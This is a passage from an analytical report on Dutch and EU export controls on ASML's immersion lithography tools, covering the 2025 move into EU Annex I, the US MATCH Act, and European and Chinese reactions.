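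The immersion tools with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less are now in entry 3B501.f.1.b. The European Commission used the Dutch test unchanged, with the same limits of 45 nm and 1.50 nm and the same K = 0.25. It also kept the older entry, which uses K = 0.35, so Annex I now contains two formulas for the same quantity, with a cross-reference between them.

| Overlay of immersion tool | From 1 September 2023 | From 7 September 2024 | From 15 November 2025 |
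|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | Dutch list | Dutch list (3B801.f.5) | Annex I (3B501.f.1.b) |
| Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Not listed | Dutch list (3B801.f.6) | Dutch list (3B801.f.6) |
| Above 2.40 nm | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The Netherlands then removed the duplicates from its own law. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), published in the Staatscourant on 24 November with effect from 15 November, withdrew the second Dutch list, of October 2024, because every item on it was now in Annex I. It also deleted five equipment entries, including 3B801.f.5, from the chip-equipment list and kept the rest. Only two items in the EU update had been outside the Dutch controls, and the ministry knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either.

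Little changed for ASML in practice. Dutch customs replaced existing licences for the transferred items with licences under Article 12 of the Dual-Use Regulation. The new licences covered the remaining term and value, and exporters did not have to apply again. Under Article 12, the authorities of the member state where the exporter is established decide whether to grant a licence, so ASML still applies in the Netherlands and the Dutch government can still approve or refuse each sale.

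The government lost control over the list entry. It could have repealed 3B801.f.5 or changed its threshold by ministerial order, whereas changing 3B501.f.1.b takes an EU act. In return, all 27 member states must now require a licence for the same machines. Outside the EU, the United Kingdom was replacing its own 2024 entries with a version of the 500 series, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

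### Whether Article 17 allows listing without consensus

Article 17 lets the European Commission amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the control groups or by ratifying treaties. In its explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025* (2025), the Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of list changes in 2024. It then took the position that Article 17 covers commitments that member states have made as Wassenaar members but that are not yet on the Wassenaar list.

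The wording supports this reading because it refers to commitments that states have accepted, not to lists that a group has adopted. Even an adopted Wassenaar entry is only a political commitment by each government, and a government can make the same commitment when another objects.

But states must have accepted the commitments "as members" of a group. If Wassenaar makes commitments by consensus, a text that failed to win consensus arguably creates none, leaving only an agreement among EU governments. The Commission wrote that the member states had all accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", which cannot be literally true of Cyprus, since it belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. According to the preamble to the same regulation, decisions on what to control are taken within the framework of internationally agreed controls. That description fits poorly with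 items that the international groups did not agree to control.

The more serious objection concerns the limits of delegated power. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only non-essential parts of a law, and the law must define how far the power goes. The link to international commitments is one such limit. If a notification from the member states satisfies it, governments and the Commission can together list almost anything, and Parliament can only object afterwards, whereas ordinary legislation would have needed its approval.

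The Commission's reading is therefore reasonable for a text that governments negotiated at Wassenaar and one or a few members then blocked, but it would be hard to defend for an item that nobody had raised there. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies to the immersion tools, because the regulation gives the date of the member states' notification but not the text of their commitments. Hogan Lovells describes the 500 series as items "blocked at the multilateral level", which would imply that a lithography proposal had failed at Wassenaar, but offers no evidence for individual entries. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* is worded more carefully and refers to risks on which the groups could not agree unanimously.

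At the EU's 2025 Export Control Forum, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič presented the update as a significant shift away from relying on international consensus, according to Hogan Lovells. The legal text is less explicit about this change.

Neither Parliament nor the Council stopped the regulation, which shows that they accepted it politically but does not create a legal power to adopt it. No EU court appears to have ruled on whether that power exists. A challenge would probably have to come from a company, and ASML would gain little by winning one. If a court struck out 3B501.f.1.b, the Netherlands could restore its own licence requirement under Article 9 within days, while the other member states would be left without a control.

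The European Commission kept to its interpretation in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 24 July, again citing commitments by member states as a basis for updating Annex I. It also asked for its delegated powers to continue for another five years. The first term began on 9 September 2021, and the report was due nine months before that term ended.

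### The November 2026 update

The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026, just after that first term expired. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update combined decisions taken in 2025 by Wassenaar and two other groups with additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar, so the EU was using the same route a second time. Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 appeared on 19 November and took effect the next day.

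*Check your material master*, a guide by the trade-compliance software company AEB, lists new items under 3B501, including equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for EUV lithography and EUV masks. The Dutch extension of April 2025 already covered some equipment for molybdenum and ruthenium deposition and for wafer cleaning, so the update probably moved more of the Dutch list into EU law, though how much depends on the exact thresholds.

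Neither AEB nor The Brussels Times mentions immersion tools with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. Both list only some of the changes, so this doesn't prove that the control on these tools stayed national. Still, a new EU-wide control on two ASML models would be a surprising omission.

The Dutch list still included lithography in July 2026, when the Commission published a new compilation of national lists. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) described Dutch entries for lithography, deposition, etching and metrology equipment, alongside lists from Spain and Finland. Because 3B801.f.5 had moved to Annex I eight months earlier, the remaining lithography entries were presumably 3B801.f.6 and the entry for equipment that raises output.

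In 2025 the Dutch government amended its list ten days after the EU regulation appeared. By 5 December 2026, sixteen days after the new regulation, there was no sign of a similar amendment. Some items may therefore be on both lists for now. If so, the EU entry prevails, because Article 9 covers only items outside Annex I. The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i appear to remain under Dutch control alone, which the Dutch government can still change or repeal without asking the rest of the EU.

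## Consequences for relations with the United States and China

The Dutch government now decides whether ASML may ship its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, two older immersion DUV tools, to customers in China. From late 2023 until September 2024, the US government made that decision, although ASML builds the machines in the Netherlands.

### How licensing moved from Washington to The Hague

The main US rules on dual-use exports, the Export Administration Regulations, also cover some goods made abroad. A foreign product bound for China normally falls under them if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 the United States announced a threshold of zero for immersion tools with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, if the buyer would use them to make advanced logic chips. Any controlled American part was then enough to bring such a tool under the US rules. This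 is known as extraterritorial control, because one state claims the right to license exports from another.

Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with separate American and Dutch requirements, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The United States became interested in these models after Chinese firms such as SMIC made advanced chips with multi-pass printing. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the technique could eventually take Chinese chipmakers to the 3 nm generation, but would spoil too many chips to be profitable.

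Section 734.4(a)(3) of the US regulations sets the zero threshold, but the threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on an export control list. When trade minister Reinette Klever added the two models to the Dutch list on 7 September 2024, this exception took effect and ASML had to apply to the Dutch government instead.

The restriction largely stayed in place. ASML (2024) called the move a "technical change" that would harmonise licensing, and expected no effect on its 2024 outlook or longer-term scenarios. This expectation was plausible because sales to advanced Chinese plants already needed a licence. The Dutch rule formally covers more destinations and uses, but the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stressed that the measure was not an export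 ban.

### How much sovereignty the Dutch list protects

The exception requires only that the exporting country list the machine. The Netherlands doesn't have to refuse any licence or consult Washington. This gives it more control over exports, since it can approve a sale that American officials would have blocked.

The exception is part of American law, however, and the United States can withdraw it. The Netherlands also can't repeal its own entry for the two models without bringing back the American licence requirement. Klever said she had acted for security reasons, but Reuters noted that the Dutch text adopted American wording in its passages on lithography.

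Because the Dutch government makes the licensing decision, it is also the one to lobby. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. Press reports attributed the revocation to an American request. The Netherlands could have refused such a request, but it would be solely responsible for granting one.

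If the Wassenaar Arrangement had listed the tools, 41 other states would have had the same entry on their control lists, and China would have found it harder to treat the control as a Dutch choice. The listing would have helped the Netherlands less with American pressure, because Wassenaar members agree on what needs a licence but not on when to refuse one, and by 2026 the dispute with Washington was mostly about refusals.

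### What the MATCH Act would require

On 2 April 2026 members of both parties announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The Senate version is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced with three colleagues on 13 April. It works in stages:

1. Within 60 days of the law's enactment, the US commerce and state departments list the equipment and the Chinese plants that need controls.
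2. They press allied producer countries to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones.
3. After 150 days they certify whether each country has done so. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If a country has not complied, and the departments certify that diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that country's exports.

The bill requires the equipment list to include all immersion DUV tools, whereas the Dutch list covers only those with an overlay of 2.40 nm or less. It also requires a policy of denying licences for any destination in China, except for existing plants that foreign companies own and operate. The Netherlands assesses applications case by case, so it would not meet this second requirement even if it listed every immersion tool ASML makes.

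ASML could hardly avoid the bill by replacing American parts. It covers foreign products with any American content, and also those containing chips presumably designed or made, even indirectly, with American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such chips.

The servicing rules concern machines that Chinese customers already own. They cover a long list of Chinese-owned plants, including those of Huawei, Hua Hong and SMIC, and count repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting as servicing. The Dutch controls on spare parts and software apply only to listed machines, whereas the Senate bill would also bar technicians from giving phone support for older ones. A sales ban only limits the growth of China's production capacity, but a servicing ban could reduce existing capacity because lithography machines need regular maintenance.

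The U.S. House of Representatives has a milder version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the differences between the two matter to the Netherlands.

| Provision | Senate bill, 13 April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for exports to listed plants | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
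| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

Officials have some room to approve an application under a presumption of denial, but almost none under a policy of denial. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that objections from allies and American technology companies had led to the removal of some restrictions, but that a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion tools remained. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that the removed restrictions included a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *MATCH Act* (2026).

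### The sponsors' case

The sponsors make a security argument and a commercial one. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that China cannot make its own advanced chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. Ricketts argued that existing controls target named companies, that Beijing evades these controls through front companies, and that American rules are stricter than allies' rules. "This status quo puts American companies last," he said in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner.

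The point about front companies is a fair criticism of controls that depend on a buyer's name, but it applies less to the Dutch rule, which requires a licence for a listed machine whoever buys it. The commercial argument makes sense for etching and deposition tools, where American manufacturers compete with foreign ones. It is weak for immersion lithography, where ASML competes with Nikon and no American company would gain the lost sales, so the case for controlling these machines has to rest on security.

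ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, countered in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dassen has a commercial interest in saying so, but he and Mast could both be right. A ban could hold back Chinese chipmakers for several years and still give them a stronger reason to buy domestic machines later.

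### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June 2026, on the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated afterwards. In November the foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners".

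According to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026), Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU.

Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The French minister, Nicolas Forissier, said they were worried and wanted to discuss it. Germany also has an industrial interest because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss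 warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately.

EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing. He also said that the EU's controls were effective, with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). Outsiders can't verify that claim, and it doesn't address the main objection of the bill's sponsors, which is to sales that European rules allow and that therefore don't count as leakage. A Chinese chipmaker can use a legally exported ASML machine for multi-pass printing.

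This was a change from 2023, when Liesje Schreinemacher had avoided joint EU bargaining. Three years later Sjoerdsma needed the other governments, because the Netherlands had little to bargain with on its own. The EU listing of the newest immersion tools in November 2025 probably helped him, although the bill would also affect the two older models.

European officials could not easily negotiate with the White House either. A senior European official said the White House had answered EU complaints about the MATCH Act by calling it an initiative of Congress alone (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

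### The defence bill

The sponsors want to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The responsible Senate committee approved its version of the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. By July, lawmakers were moving to include three export control measures aimed at China.

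On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for three bills, chiefly a ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced AI processors to China.

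As of 5 December, Congress had not held a final vote, and it was unclear whether the package would include the MATCH Act and, if so, in which version. News reports still cited the Senate's deadline of 150 days, although the House committee had chosen 240. The longer deadline would give the Netherlands three more months to negotiate or change its own rules.

### China's official responses

China objected at each stage, and its ministries blamed the United States at least as much as the Netherlands. In March 2023, the day after Schreinemacher's announcement, China's foreign ministry said it was dissatisfied with Dutch interference in normal trade between companies and had complained to the Dutch government. The commerce ministry again said it was dissatisfied when the Netherlands published the rule that summer.

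In September 2024 China's commerce ministry responded to the control on the two older models by accusing the United States of coercing other countries into tighter chip controls to preserve its dominance. It urged the Netherlands not to abuse export controls and to protect the two countries' common business interests. The ministry thus treated the Dutch measure as an American policy, which the Dutch government denies, but left China room to keep trading with the Netherlands. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the measures planned for the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

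Evidence of retaliation for the ASML controls is weaker. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making some chips. The timing suggests a link, but the requirement applied to all destinations, and China cited national security and said it was not targeting any particular country. The American controls of October 2022 had also given China a reason to retaliate, so it might have imposed the requirement without the Dutch rule.

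In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The order named the United States as its target. China has issued no comparable order naming the Netherlands over lithography.

In October 2025 China acted directly against a Dutch decision that did not concern ASML. The Dutch government had taken emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products, and its commerce ministry blamed the Dutch intervention for the shortages that followed. The episode shows that China is able and willing to put pressure on the Netherlands alone, which makes its restraint over ASML more notable. One likely reason for that restraint is that Chinese chipmakers still want ASML's machines and servicing, and could lose access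 to both if China responded more harshly.

### ASML's sales to China

China's share of ASML's sales rose sharply after the Netherlands introduced its licence requirement, according to figures for 2022 to 2024 from the company's annual reports. Stanciuc, citing Politico, put the 2025 share at nearly a third, and Quell reported ASML's forecast for 2026.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Dutch licence requirement for immersion DUV tools |
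|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 14% | None |
| 2023 | About 26% | Newest models, from September |
| 2024 | About 36% | Newest models, plus two older ones from September |
| 2025 | Nearly a third | Both groups |
| 2026 | About 20% (forecast) | Both groups |

The rise in ASML's sales to China in 2023 does not show that the controls failed, because much of the equipment was for older kinds of chips and needed no Dutch licence. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders and could fill more of them that year because customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Chinese buyers had good reason to stock up before the rules tightened, so the prospect of controls may have temporarily increased sales.

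The later fall in China's share of ASML's sales can't be attributed to the Dutch rule either. Chinese demand was likely to drop anyway as that early buying ended, and the share also depends on sales everywhere else. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 reached a record €11.7 billion on demand for AI chips, about 56% more than the €7.5 billion of a year earlier. If total sales grew that fast for a whole year while sales to China stayed the same, China's share would fall from 33% to about 21% even if no licence were refused. Growth over the full year may well be slower, in which case sales to China must have fallen too, but the percentages alone don't show how much of that fall Dutch licensing caused.

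The MATCH Act could have a much clearer effect. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. That is about half of China's current share, so on that estimate ASML would keep some of its business there. Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The Senate text makes that possible, because it also covers equipment that China cannot yet make in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. ASML's dry DUV machines, which need no Dutch licence, might meet that description.
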